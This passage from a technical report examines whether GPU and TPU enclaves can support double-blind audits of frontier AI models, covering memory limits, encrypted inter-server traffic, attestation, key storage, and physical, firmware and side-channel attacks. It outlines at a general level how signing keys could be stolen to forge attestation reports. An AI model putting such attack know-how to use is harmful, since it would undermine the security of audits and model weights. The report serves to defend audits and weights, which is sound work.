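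Attestation appears to be quick. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds to attest a processor and an H200 GPU together. However, their verifier ran on the same machine and skipped some checks because the processor was a pre-production model and the software didn't recognize all of the GPU's measurements. A remote auditor making every check would wait somewhat longer. A public service can reuse a recent result for many requests, and *OpenPcc* (2026) reports that this adds a few milliseconds per request.

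The most important missing measurement is of traffic between servers. In ordinary AI clusters, a GPU can send data directly to the network card (GPUDirect RDMA), but confidential-computing mode blocks this. Data must instead go from the GPU to its server's CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to the second GPU, passing through a bounce buffer at each end. Khan and colleagues did not measure a model running this way, and Yin and Wang leave it for future work.

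Inside one server, Yin and Wang moved data between two confidential B300s at 510 GB per second over NVLink. The encrypted path to the CPU carried 11 GB per second in the same study and 3.5 GB per second in that of Khan and colleagues. These speeds suggest that tensor parallelism across servers would have only a small fraction of its usual bandwidth. When Yin and Wang switched NVLink off, the GPUs fell back on ordinary network software and exchanged about 10 MB per second.

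Nvidia and the processor makers plan to replace the bounce buffer with a standard called TDISP, which lets a GPU or network card join the enclave and encrypt its own traffic. That should speed up both the link to the processor and the link between servers. In the studies published by August 2026, TDISP was still a future improvement.

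## How large a model fits

To run at normal speed, a model has to fit in the memory of the GPUs inside the enclave. Its weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. GLM-5.1, the 744-billion-parameter model that Pour Demain tested, needs 744 GB at 8 bits (one byte) per weight. That is too much for a server with eight H100s, which has 640 GB, but it fits on one with eight H200s, which has 1,128 GB. At 16 bits, the model needs 1,488 GB. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid found 183 GB of usable memory on each B200, so eight B200s have 1,464 GB, which is 24 GB too little. Confidential-computing mode takes up only a fixed 700 MB on each B200.

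Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security firm Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, puts the largest at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. A model with two trillion parameters would need 4,000 GB of memory for its weights at 16 bits each, or 2,000 GB at 8 bits. A common 4-bit format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 weights, so it averages 4.5 bits per weight and would need about 1,125 GB.

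The table shows how much memory would be left after loading the weights. The figures for Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, come from the company's June 2026 datasheet.

| Weights | Eight H100s (640 GB) | Eight H200s (1,128 GB) | Eight B200s (1,464 GB) | Eight Rubins (2,300 GB) | Rack of 72 Rubins (20,700 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 744 billion, 8-bit | 104 GB short | 384 GB left | 720 GB left | 1,556 GB left | 19,956 GB left |
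| 744 billion, 16-bit | 848 GB short | 360 GB short | 24 GB short | 812 GB left | 19,212 GB left |
| 2 trillion, 4-bit | 485 GB short | 3 GB left | 339 GB left | 1,175 GB left | 19,575 GB left |
| 2 trillion, 8-bit | 1,360 GB short | 872 GB short | 536 GB short | 300 GB left | 18,700 GB left |
| 2 trillion, 16-bit | 3,360 GB short | 2,872 GB short | 2,536 GB short | 1,700 GB short | 16,700 GB left |

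Mixture-of-experts models save computation but not memory, because the router may pick any expert for the next token. Qwen3.5-397B uses only 17 billion parameters per token, but all 397 billion have to be in memory.

Most of the remaining space goes to the key-value cache, the working memory of each conversation. Every layer stores two lists of numbers for each token so far, so the cache grows with the length of the text. For a model with 80 layers, 1,024 numbers in each list and two bytes per number, it takes

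2 × 80 × 1,024 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 MB per token

The cache for the virology test's 300 question-and-answer pairs, at about 1,200 tokens per pair, would take up 118 GB if the server ran them all at once. A single agent with a million accumulated tokens would need 328 GB, more than eight Rubins would have left after loading the two-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits. Some newer models compress the cache and need much less memory. An auditor short of memory can also run fewer conversations at a time.

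Fine-tuning needs much more memory. A common method of updating every weight takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the GPUs also hold gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages per weight. GLM-5.1 would then need 11.9 TB, and the two-trillion-parameter model would need 32 TB, which is more than a Rubin rack holds. An auditor testing whether a little extra training revives dangerous knowledge would probably have to use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed.

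### From one GPU to eight

An enclave can now hold more than one GPU, but it was limited to one when Nvidia first released confidential computing for its GPUs in 2023. One H100 has 80 GB of memory, enough for a model of about 70 billion parameters at 8 bits. Google's double-blind pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used one H100.

Protected PCIe mode removed this limit in 2025. The mode, described in NVIDIA's *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability*, places eight H100s or H200s and the four switches that connect them in one confidential virtual machine. The attestation evidence covers both the GPUs and the switches. Because these GPUs don't encrypt what they send one another, a host that physically tapped the links could read the data. The traffic is mostly activations, which can reveal a good deal about both the weights and the questions. A developer with a very valuable model might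 therefore refuse to use this mode in someone else's data center.

Blackwell servers encrypt the links. According to NVIDIA, the B200 and B300 both support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs.

Some published runs on these machines are better evidence of capacity than others. Asad and Grunseid ran the 229-billion-parameter MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, but its 4-bit weights take up about 129 GB and would fit on one. Their 8-bit run of Qwen3.5-397B needed at least three B200s. The GLM-5.1 test is stronger evidence because its 8-bit weights fill two-thirds of the memory on eight H200s. Tinfoil has also run Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, on confidential B300s.

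People may still believe in a one-GPU limit partly because the support lists are confusing. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers confidential containers (packaged applications that each run in their own confidential virtual machine), lists the H100 twice, as a single-GPU device in the ordinary confidential mode and as a multi-GPU device in Protected PCIe mode. According to the same page, all the GPUs on a host must be assigned to one virtual machine. An auditor who uses this software on an eight-GPU server therefore has to take the whole server, even for a model that would fit on one GPU.

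### Racks of 72 GPUs

The usual unit for serving a frontier model is now larger than eight GPUs. Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect 72 GPUs closely enough that software can treat them as one machine. Nvidia wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI was using GB200 and GB300 racks on Google Cloud for some of its most demanding work, including ChatGPT. An auditor who wants to test a model exactly as customers use it may therefore need a trusted execution environment that covers a whole rack.

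It is not clear how much protection the GB200 and GB300 offer. Both combine Blackwell GPUs, which have a confidential-computing mode, with Nvidia's Grace processor. Nvidia's *Inside the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform* lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for its successor, Vera. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* suggests that only the small GB10 chip lacks it. In October 2026 Nvidia extended its confidential-computing support to Grace Blackwell racks, as reported in Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), and Google extended its own support to machines with GB300 racks.

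These statements would be consistent if the GPUs protect their own memory while the Grace processor relies on something weaker than an encrypted virtual machine. On the same day, Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, in which a customer rents an entire physical server and manages all its software. The customer could then keep the cloud company's software off the processor without encrypting the processor's memory. But this is a guess about how the Grace racks work. An auditor would need Nvidia to specify which parts of the rack encrypt data, because questions and weights normally pass through the processor before they reach the GPUs.

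Bare metal also suits developers better than auditors. NVIDIA says that AI labs and model owners "operate and verify the environment themselves", which keeps the infrastructure provider out. But in a double-blind test, the auditor needs protection from the developer. The auditor would have to check a signed report covering all the software on the server and confirm that the developer could not log in after the report was made.

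The Vera Rubin rack is the first in which Nvidia says every major part is protected. In the datasheet, Nvidia promises one trusted execution environment across 72 GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the links between them. VentureBeat called the rack the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing on all three. If the protection works as Nvidia describes, the rack's 20.7 TB of memory would hold a model with a few trillion parameters at 16 bits, with plenty of room for the cache.

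Cloud companies have begun to offer these racks. NVIDIA (2026) announced in May that Vera Rubin was ramping into full production. Patrizio (2026), in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, reported on October 1 that CoreWeave had the racks. Google planned general availability in Europe for November, according to ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026). But customers may not be able to rent a rack with the protection switched on, and NVIDIA's support list for confidential containers includes no racks. By early December 2026, no independent group appeared to have published a test of a confidential rack's speed or security.

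| Nvidia system | Protected area | Links between GPUs | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 in the ordinary mode | One GPU | None | Available since 2023 |
| H100 or H200 server in Protected PCIe mode | Eight GPUs, four switches | Unencrypted | In use, tested with 744 billion parameters |
| B200 or B300 server | Up to eight GPUs | Encrypted | In use, with several published speed tests |
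| GB200 or GB300 rack | Unclear for the Grace processors | Unclear | Support announced in October 2026 |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 GPUs, 36 processors | Encrypted, according to Nvidia | Racks available, no known independent test |

Nvidia's October announcement also covered eight-GPU Rubin servers with Intel-compatible processors. In the near future, these may be more useful to auditors than a rack, because one server could hold two trillion parameters at 8 bits and resembles the machines that independent groups have already tested.

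### Between servers

If a model needs more than one server and no protected rack is available, the network becomes the main obstacle, because data has to detour through both servers' processors. Pinned memory can normally speed up this detour, but Asad and Grunseid found that their confidential machines did not support it. The data therefore has to use the encrypted channel that carries all traffic between each GPU and its processor.

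In a bulk-transfer test on a B200, the encrypted channel to the GPU carried about 10 GB per second. Only about one processor core encrypts for each GPU at a time, and using 16 threads slowed copies to the GPU from 10.2 to 5.4 GB per second. Each GPU has its own channel, so eight might carry 80 GB per second together.

How much this slows a model depends on how the developer divides it among servers. Take a model with 80 layers and a width of 6,000, at two bytes per activation. With tensor parallelism, the servers combine 12,000 bytes per token twice in every layer, or 1.92 MB per token. Processing 32 prompts of 1,024 tokens would involve about 63 GB of data, which would take 0.8 seconds at 80 GB per second, excluding any other delay.

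The developer could instead put the first 40 layers on one server and the other 40 on the second, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. Each token's activations would then cross the network only once. The same prompts would send 0.39 GB across the network, which would take about 5 milliseconds. Writing an answer would also require one crossing per token instead of 160, which would reduce the total delay because every crossing adds a fixed delay. Two servers with eight B200s each together have 2,928 GB of memory, enough for the two-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits. Pipeline parallelism is probably the most practical way to run such a model on current confidential servers, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure any model split across servers.

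Large public services often also use some machines to read prompts (prefill) and others to write answers (decode), because the two jobs strain the hardware differently. The prefill machine then has to send the key-value cache to the decode machine. At 0.33 MB per token, the cache for a 32,000-token prompt is about 10.5 GB and would take about a second to send through one encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid expect this arrangement to be harder to build with confidential computing, though they did not test it. An audit can avoid the problem by doing both jobs on the same machines, but a company that wanted to serve the public from enclaves might have to redesign its service.

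The auditor also has to verify many devices as one system. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, described this problem in a conference talk about attesting Vera Rubin racks. The system has to tie each report to the connected device so that an operator can't relay a protected GPU's report while using an unprotected one. They also listed inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policies, and presented a multi-node solution from Nvidia.

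Having more devices also makes a failed startup more likely. A Vera Rubin rack has 108 GPUs and processors, not counting the switches. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing its check at startup, perhaps because someone had forgotten a firmware update, about one start in ten would fail. An operator might then be tempted to loosen the checks. The auditor should agree beforehand on which failures are acceptable, because the decision will be harder to make calmly while an expensive rack sits idle.

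### The TDISP standard

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is the industry's proposed remedy for the slow detour. The host first assigns a device, such as a GPU or a network card, to the confidential virtual machine and locks its settings. The virtual machine then authenticates the device and checks its signed measurements and locked settings. If these checks pass, the device may read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, and hardware encrypts the traffic. If the host later tries to change the settings, the device leaves its trusted state and loses that access.

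If both the GPU and the network card support TDISP, they can exchange data directly again without leaving the protected area. Asad and Grunseid expect this to remove the detour and restore the fast transfers that depend on pinned memory. Data sent between servers would still need encryption, and the auditor would also have to trust the network card's firmware.

When Asad and Grunseid wrote their paper in mid-2026, the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their combination of Intel processors and B200s. The processor, GPU, network card and their drivers must all support TDISP, so one late supplier can delay the others. TDISP also authenticates devices one at a time, so it doesn't provide a way to verify a whole rack.

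### Serving code that developers wrote themselves

The published speed tests mostly used open models and widely available serving software. Large developers write much of their own serving code, often for one architecture and one type of chip. Nvidia promises on its product page that companies can move any model into an enclave without code changes, but the FAQ on the same page limits this to "many supported workloads".

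The confidential mode disables some features, and code that depends on them has to change. For example, Asad and Grunseid had to adapt a routine that used multicast, in which a switch sends one GPU's data to several others at once. The mode also turns off Nvidia's tools for measuring what happens inside the GPU, because those measurements could leak secrets. Engineers would have to look for many performance problems on an unprotected machine, where some of them don't occur.

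The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic requires that every party be able to audit the program inside the enclave. The program is a generic loader for many models, and the weights and architecture description arrive separately, encrypted. The loader must not contain the developer's secrets, since anyone who obtained its files could extract them by reverse-engineering. A generic loader works well for a standard architecture. But specialized code is often faster because it is written around an unusual architecture, so publishing it would reveal what the developer wants to hide. The developer could encrypt that code too, but the auditor would then need a way to check it without reading it.

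Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, intends to release the full serving software for Model Vault, its private hosting service, so that independent auditors can confirm that the software doesn't log or leak data. Cohere sells privacy to businesses, so it gains something from this openness. A company that competes mainly on the speed and price of its models has less reason to publish its code.

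Commercial demand may still lead developers to do much of the work that audits need. Nvidia says that Dell and SpaceXAI use its confidential computing to protect model weights on customers' premises. Google has also offered Gemini on Blackwell GPUs through Google Distributed Cloud, so customers can run it near their sensitive data. Once a company has adapted its serving code for such a product, an audit can reuse that code. These products also show that some developers will put secret weights on machines in customers' buildings if the contract is valuable enough.

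### TPUs, Trainium and Anthropic's two designs

Nvidia's confidential mode doesn't cover a model that runs on another company's chips. Anthropic, for instance, uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well as Nvidia GPUs. A guide it wrote with Pattern Labs describes two ways to include an AI chip, or accelerator, in an enclave.

The first is native support, in which the accelerator has its own protected memory, encryption and attestation. There are two versions of this:

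- The accelerator alone receives the decryption key, and the main processor only passes along encrypted data. The processor then needs no enclave.
- An enclave on the processor decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the accelerator. Nvidia's H100 normally works this way, so the processor has to be trustworthy too.

The second way is to bridge an ordinary accelerator to an enclave on the processor. The hardware or the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) allows only the enclave to use the accelerator. Alternatively, the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, counts as the enclave. Data travels unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach is "not airtight". To make it secure, they would add memory encryption and isolation to the accelerator and disable debugging on it. A bridge would let a developer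 use chips it already owns, but the auditor would have to trust the host more than with native support.

Both designs treat the accelerator as a single device. The guide does not cover the security of links between accelerators, so it does not settle how to protect a model spread over dozens of chips.

The guide discusses in detail where to keep the key to the weights. The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient place, but someone who took over the developer's administrator account could change the access rules and decrypt the model. Keeping the key on the developer's own server avoids that risk if the developer's engineers can build the key storage and the attestation checks correctly. The third option is to create the key inside the enclave and never let it out. According to the guide, the two highest security levels in RAND's framework for protecting weights effectively require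 this. However, some enclaves have no permanent storage, so an enclave of this kind would have to stay running to preserve the key. An audit on several servers would also need a safe way to pass the key from one enclave to the next.

Google announced its first confidential TPU in November 2026. The TPU 8tx combines Google's TPU 8t chips with AMD processors, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. Google normally pairs the 8t with its own Axion processor. TechRadar suggests Google chose AMD because its audited confidential software runs only on x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make. For an audit, the number of TPUs that can share one protected area matters most, because a frontier model will not fit on a few.

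Amazon does not appear to have announced a comparable mode for Trainium. Its Nitro system already restricts what Amazon's staff can do on its servers, and a third party has reviewed those restrictions, but an auditor worried about the developer needs more than that. If a Claude model runs on several kinds of chip, auditing the Nvidia version would be easiest. The auditor would then need evidence that the versions on other chips use the same weights and behave nearly the same way.

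### When the model still doesn't fit

The simplest workaround is to quantize the model. Going from 16 bits to the 4.5-bit format cuts the memory for weights by 72%, so the weights of a two-trillion-parameter model can fit on eight B200s. The score is most useful if the developer already serves the quantized version.

An auditor with a small test can also accept a much slower run. The weights that don't fit on the GPUs can stay in the encrypted memory of the main processor, and the GPUs can load them again for every token. Asad and Grunseid advise against this because of the slow encrypted channel, which is good advice for a public service but less so for a one-off audit. Suppose eight B200s keep 200 GB free for the cache and run the two-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits. They hold 1,264 GB of weights, so another 2,736 GB must cross the channels for each token:

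2,736 GB / 80 GB per second ≈ 34 seconds

The server can generate the next token of all 300 virology answers in the same pass, so a thousand tokens per answer would take about nine and a half hours. In another test, the same team measured only 3.5 GB per second per GPU, which would stretch the run to a little over a day. Either time would be acceptable for a regulator that has a week. The server would need about 3 TB of ordinary memory and software that loads weights efficiently in this mode.

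Long agent tasks would be impractical. An agent would take about 20 days to write 50,000 tokens at the faster speed, not counting the extra time from its larger cache and from waiting for tools. The auditor would need a quantized model or more servers to run such tasks.

The last option is to run the test in the developer's own cluster, where the model already runs at full size and speed. If the cluster has no suitable enclave, the developer can read the questions, so the auditor should use only questions it doesn't need to keep secret and save its best ones for a smaller or slower test inside an enclave. The auditor can still check afterward that the agreed model produced the answers, for example by re-running a sample in a small enclave a few layers at a time.

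## What the hardware guarantee rests on

A regulator that accepts a signed virology score trusts the chip, the company that made it and everyone who can reach the machine. It assumes that the chip maker has kept its signing keys safe and doesn't forge reports, that the closed firmware is sound, and that nobody has physically tampered with the machine. It also assumes that other software on the same hardware can't learn anything useful from traces the computation leaves, and that verifiers reject firmware versions the maker has withdrawn. Researchers have shown that several of these assumptions can fail.

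### Keys and firmware

The signing keys matter most, because every other check depends on them. Someone who has a chip's signing key, or can certify a new one, can sign a report for an enclave that doesn't exist. The nonce and software hashes would look right, since the forger can fill in the values the verifier expects. The developer's key server would release the key for the weights to an ordinary computer, and the auditor would send its questions there.

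A thief with one chip's key can forge reports only from that chip, and the maker can revoke the chip's certificate once somebody notices. Stealing the maker's certification keys would let a thief forge reports from any number of invented chips. The maker could do the same, as could a government that forced it to cooperate. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, regards the makers' control of the keys as the hardest part of the technology to accept.

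A flaw in the closed firmware could expose the enclave's memory or make the chip sign false measurements. A valid report identifies the firmware version, but *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation alone can't rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors. Independent certification would help. But according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, none of the main processor makers' confidential-computing platforms had gone through Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products. The scheme also lacked a suitable set of requirements for them. Users therefore depend on the makers' documentation and on outside researchers who look for flaws.

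*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that an attacker could use software alone to extract the root secret of AMD's Milan generation of server processors. Anyone with that secret should also be able to calculate the signing key for a fully patched firmware version, so checking the version in AMD's certificate would not be enough. An auditor would be safer refusing Milan processors altogether.

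Most flaws are less fundamental. The hardware maker releases a fix and withdraws its approval of the old version, but this protects an audit only if the verifier checks an up-to-date list of approved versions. A host could deliberately leave one machine unpatched. That machine's report would correctly show the old version, but the attack would still work if the auditor's software didn't check it. Gloria Z expects an adversary to look for such lapses before trying anything more sophisticated.

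### Physical access and shared hardware

In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical physical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both require installing a device inside the server and can expose secrets from an enclave's memory. TEE.fail can also expose the key that signs attestation reports, using equipment that costs less than $1,000, according to Imamura. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way current processors encrypt memory, so a lasting fix needs new hardware.

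A thief would do better to steal the signing key than the weights themselves. Copying hundreds of gigabytes of weights out of encrypted memory would be slow, but the key is only a few dozen bytes long, and a thief who has it can trick the developer into sending the weights. The GPU's own protection wouldn't prevent this, because the weights normally pass through the CPU first.

ANSSI notes that hardware makers explicitly exclude attackers with physical access from those their products are meant to withstand. They also exclude supply-chain attacks, including those by states. Yet sellers often present confidential computing as equivalent to running the work on the customer's own premises.

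A host that never opens the case may still learn something from signals such as how long operations take or which parts of memory they use. These side channels can expose encryption keys or fragments of data. The attestation report stays valid during such an attack because the software hasn't changed. ANSSI says the makers don't claim to have dealt with several known techniques, and that software can't fully prevent some of them.

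Outside reviews may not cover side channels either. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, excludes them from its threat model. Renting a whole server removes other customers from the machine, but the host's own software still runs on it.

An audit can itself create a small side channel. A refusal is usually much shorter than a full answer, so the host might be able to estimate from the timing of the virology test how often the model refused. Releasing all the results together, in files of a fixed size, would hide most of this information.

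ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is a worthwhile extra layer but can't protect data from a hostile administrator who mounts targeted attacks. It advises anyone worried about such attacks to choose a provider they trust or to use their own hardware in a guarded building. That is sensible advice for a single customer, but a double-blind test must protect the auditor's questions from the developer and the developer's weights from the auditor. Each party's data is most at risk on hardware in the other's building, however well guarded that building is.

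### Leaks and false scores

If an enclave signs a false score, the regulator can discover the error and order another test. But a leak of the model's weights is permanent, because new firmware protects only later audits and can't remove copies someone has already made.

A second run on another maker's hardware, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, therefore helps with false scores but not with leaks. Suppose each of two machines has a chance *p* of being compromised, and the two chances are independent. Faking matching scores requires both machines, while a leak requires only one:

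chance that both are compromised = *p*²

chance that at least one is compromised = 1 − (1 − *p*)²

If *p* is 2%, the second run cuts the chance of an undetected false score from 2% to 0.04% but raises the chance of a leak from 2% to 3.96%. These figures assume that the two machines are independent, which they rarely are in practice. A dishonest host that runs both machines can tamper with both.

For a large model, a second hardware maker is also hard to find. An auditor can switch from an Intel CPU to an AMD one, but the GPUs in both machines will usually be Nvidia's. To confirm a result without the GPU, the auditor could check a few answers on a CPU alone, several layers at a time, as AFTUNE (Jin et al.) does. This would take longer, but a small sample is enough.

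The confirming run should also expose as little as possible. A random tenth of the questions is often enough to reveal a large discrepancy, and the developer could require the second machine to be at a site that already holds its weights. The auditor can limit its losses by retiring a set of questions after a few uses and treating it as leaked. The developer has no similar remedy if its weights are stolen.

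### Choosing the host

Since the chip can't be relied on to keep out someone who can open the machine, the choice of host matters more than the basic theory of enclaves suggests. The three deployment topologies in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* each distribute trust differently. In practice the parties can choose among four kinds of host:

| Host | Who can touch the machine | What they could gain by cheating | Safeguards that help most |
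|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's site | The developer's staff | The test questions, or a better score | The auditor's own seals and cameras, unannounced inspections |
| Auditor's site | The auditor's staff | The weights, to use, sell or publish | Guards and entry rules the developer has approved, a cabinet that needs both sides' keys |
| Commercial cloud | The cloud company's staff and contractors | Little, unless the company has a stake in the developer or a competing model | Existing guards and cameras, no public record of which building holds the machine |
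| Neutral facility | The operator's staff | Little directly, but either side or a government might bribe or pressure them | Inspections by both sides, shared camera feeds, two people present at every repair |

The auditor's site is probably the weakest choice for a frontier model. Few auditors can guard a building as well as the companies they audit can, and an outside thief would choose the less secure site.

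Imamura considers a cloud company a natural candidate for neutral host, because interested parties can't easily get near its machines. But the largest cloud companies aren't always neutral. Google both built and hosted the model in its own pilot. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes major partnerships on confidential inference between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. An auditor testing one of those developers might prefer a cloud company that doesn't depend on that developer for business.

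If the parties fully trusted a neutral host, they could do without an enclave. *TRUCE* (2024), an early proposal for private benchmarks, includes a version in which a trusted third party receives both sides' files and runs the test on them unencrypted. But a stolen password or one dishonest employee could then expose everything. If the host used an enclave, an attacker would also have to defeat the hardware.

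Whichever host the parties choose, they need to know that the machine is actually there. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* points out that an attestation report looks the same whether the server is in a guarded data center or a garage. According to Sardar's *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing* (2025), the cloud provider is the only authoritative source for a machine's location, which is a problem when the aim is to avoid relying on the provider.

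One remedy is for the data center's owner to vouch for its machines. In Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the owner signs a statement that a machine with a certain identity belongs to its fleet, and the verifier looks for that identity in the attestation report. Flashbots, which runs services for blockchain traders, knew of no deployment date for Intel's scheme. On Google Cloud, Flashbots has prototyped a more elaborate scheme that compares the processor's report with one from a security module tied to the host.

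These schemes would expose a developer that claimed to use a reputable cloud but ran the test on its own premises. They can't show that the data center's owner is honest, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explicitly assumes that the provider won't physically attack the machine.

A simpler method is possible when an audit uses one dedicated server, because attestation reports identify the individual processor. The auditor could visit the site, record the processor's identity, seal the cabinet and accept reports from no other processor. The developer might have extracted the processor's key before the visit, so the two sides should pick the server at random from an unopened delivery.

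Seals protect test scores better than they protect confidential test questions or model weights. A broken seal gives the regulator a reason to cancel the certificate and repeat the test, but by then someone may have stolen the questions or weights. Protecting those requires either someone who can intervene in time, such as a guard watching the cameras, or hardware that erases its keys when opened.

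### Enough for a commercial audit?

The case for using enclaves to audit a company is fairly strong. The company doesn't control Intel, AMD or Nvidia. To steal the auditor's questions, it would have to persuade several employees to tamper with a machine that the auditor may inspect, and risk prosecution if one of them talked. Even an enclave with known weaknesses is better than the usual alternative of sending the questions to the company's servers in plain text, where reading them takes no skill.

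A developer's weights normally stay on machines that it controls or has chosen carefully, so moving them into someone else's enclave adds a risk. A sensible compromise is to run the test in the cloud that already hosts the developer's model, provided the developer doesn't own that cloud. This adds little risk to the weights and gives the auditor a host with less reason to cheat than the developer has.

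ANSSI's warning about hostile administrators still applies, so an enclave should not be the auditor's only protection. A contract, a legal penalty for tampering and the right to inspect the site make a targeted attack much less attractive. These measures do not stop a foreign intelligence service from trying to steal the weights, but the developer's ordinary servers face the same threat.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* judges the technology production-ready, but *AI Security Priorities* finds a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. They can both be right, because the chips are on sale and work at scale, but many organizations still have to build the software that manages keys, checks attestation and keeps logs without revealing secrets.

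Gloria Z hopes auditors can build on commercial private AI services, which need the same software, but warns that a company gains little from making those services withstand extreme adversaries.

### When the audited party is a state

Suppose two states agree not to develop models above a certain level of skill in virology, and each wants to test the other's models. The audited state owns the machines and may have had unsupervised access to them for years. It can order its engineers to tamper with the hardware and forbid them to talk about it. If the chip maker is based there, the state may also be able to obtain signing keys or a hidden firmware change.

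The chips' origin then becomes a political problem. If Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors were in a Chinese data center, the United States might worry that China had physically extracted a key, and China might worry that the US government had pressured the manufacturers to help it read the files. Gloria Z thinks relying on manufacturers from a single country would probably be unacceptable.

The most direct skeptics are the treaty researchers Scher and Thiergart, who see enclaves as useful for tests between states but doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced governments. They also consider a data center that both sides trust "a tall order". In such tests, cameras and inspections may have to provide most of the security.

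*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* goes further, as its title indicates. It assumes that both sides have the world's most advanced hacking abilities, and proposes that the monitored facility keep tamper-evident records of each AI workload, so that cheating should be either very likely to be detected or too small to matter. A working paper on the same proposal, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, adds that confidential data would never leave the facility, even in encrypted form, and that existing hardware could be adapted.

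This removes one of the worst dangers for the audited state, because its weights never reach a machine that the auditing state could have tampered with beforehand. It suits checks on what a data center has computed, though undeclared computation remains a problem. It is less obviously suited to a secret virology test, because the auditing state would still have to send its questions into a building the audited state controls. The auditing state could write questions it doesn't mind revealing, or test only whether the model exceeds a publicly agreed standard.

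*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats confidential computing and tamper-proofing as useful additions to on-chip verification mechanisms, but not as requirements. A treaty would be easier to defend if it could survive the failure of every enclave.

### Open chips and several roots of trust

If states or auditors can't trust a chip maker, they can ask to see its designs. OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square publish designs for security hardware, and some of this hardware is already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. Gloria Z became more optimistic after seeing companies support such work, but still thinks hardware is very far from being as easy to audit as open-source software.

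These projects cover small components that store keys or check startup code. An audit of a frontier model also relies on a server processor and several GPUs, which are far more complicated and whose designs remain secret. Even a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Inspectors could open a random sample of chips, but examining billions of transistors is hard and usually destroys the chip.

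Chipmakers could publish more of their firmware sooner, since that doesn't require a new factory. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* notes that some organizations already publish firmware or commission outside audits, but that the returns on this spending are unclear. Large customers could change that by making publication or an outside audit a condition of purchase, and governments could require the same for chips used in official audits.

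Even a fully open chip can carry a key that its maker copied, so keys need a separate solution. A physically unclonable function derives the key from tiny random differences between chips, so the maker doesn't have to generate and install one. Someone would still have to certify that the key belongs to a properly made chip.

Another approach is to require signatures from several makers, preferably in different countries. This is becoming more plausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists Huawei, Graphcore, NVIDIA and Google among the companies that have built or announced some form of confidential computing. Two states could run the same test on an American system and a Chinese one and accept the score only if the results agreed within rounding error, so faking it would require cheating on both systems.

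But each system would hold the full weights and all the questions, so either maker's country might be able to steal them. To prevent that, the parties would have to divide the computation so that no single chip held enough to reconstruct them. Cryptographic methods for doing this are still far too slow for a frontier model.

Tamper-responding enclosures may arrive sooner. In one design that Scher and Thiergart discuss, a secure processor monitors an AI chip inside a casing that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The casing would make physical attacks much harder, but both states would have to inspect how it was made, and neither could let the other install it alone.
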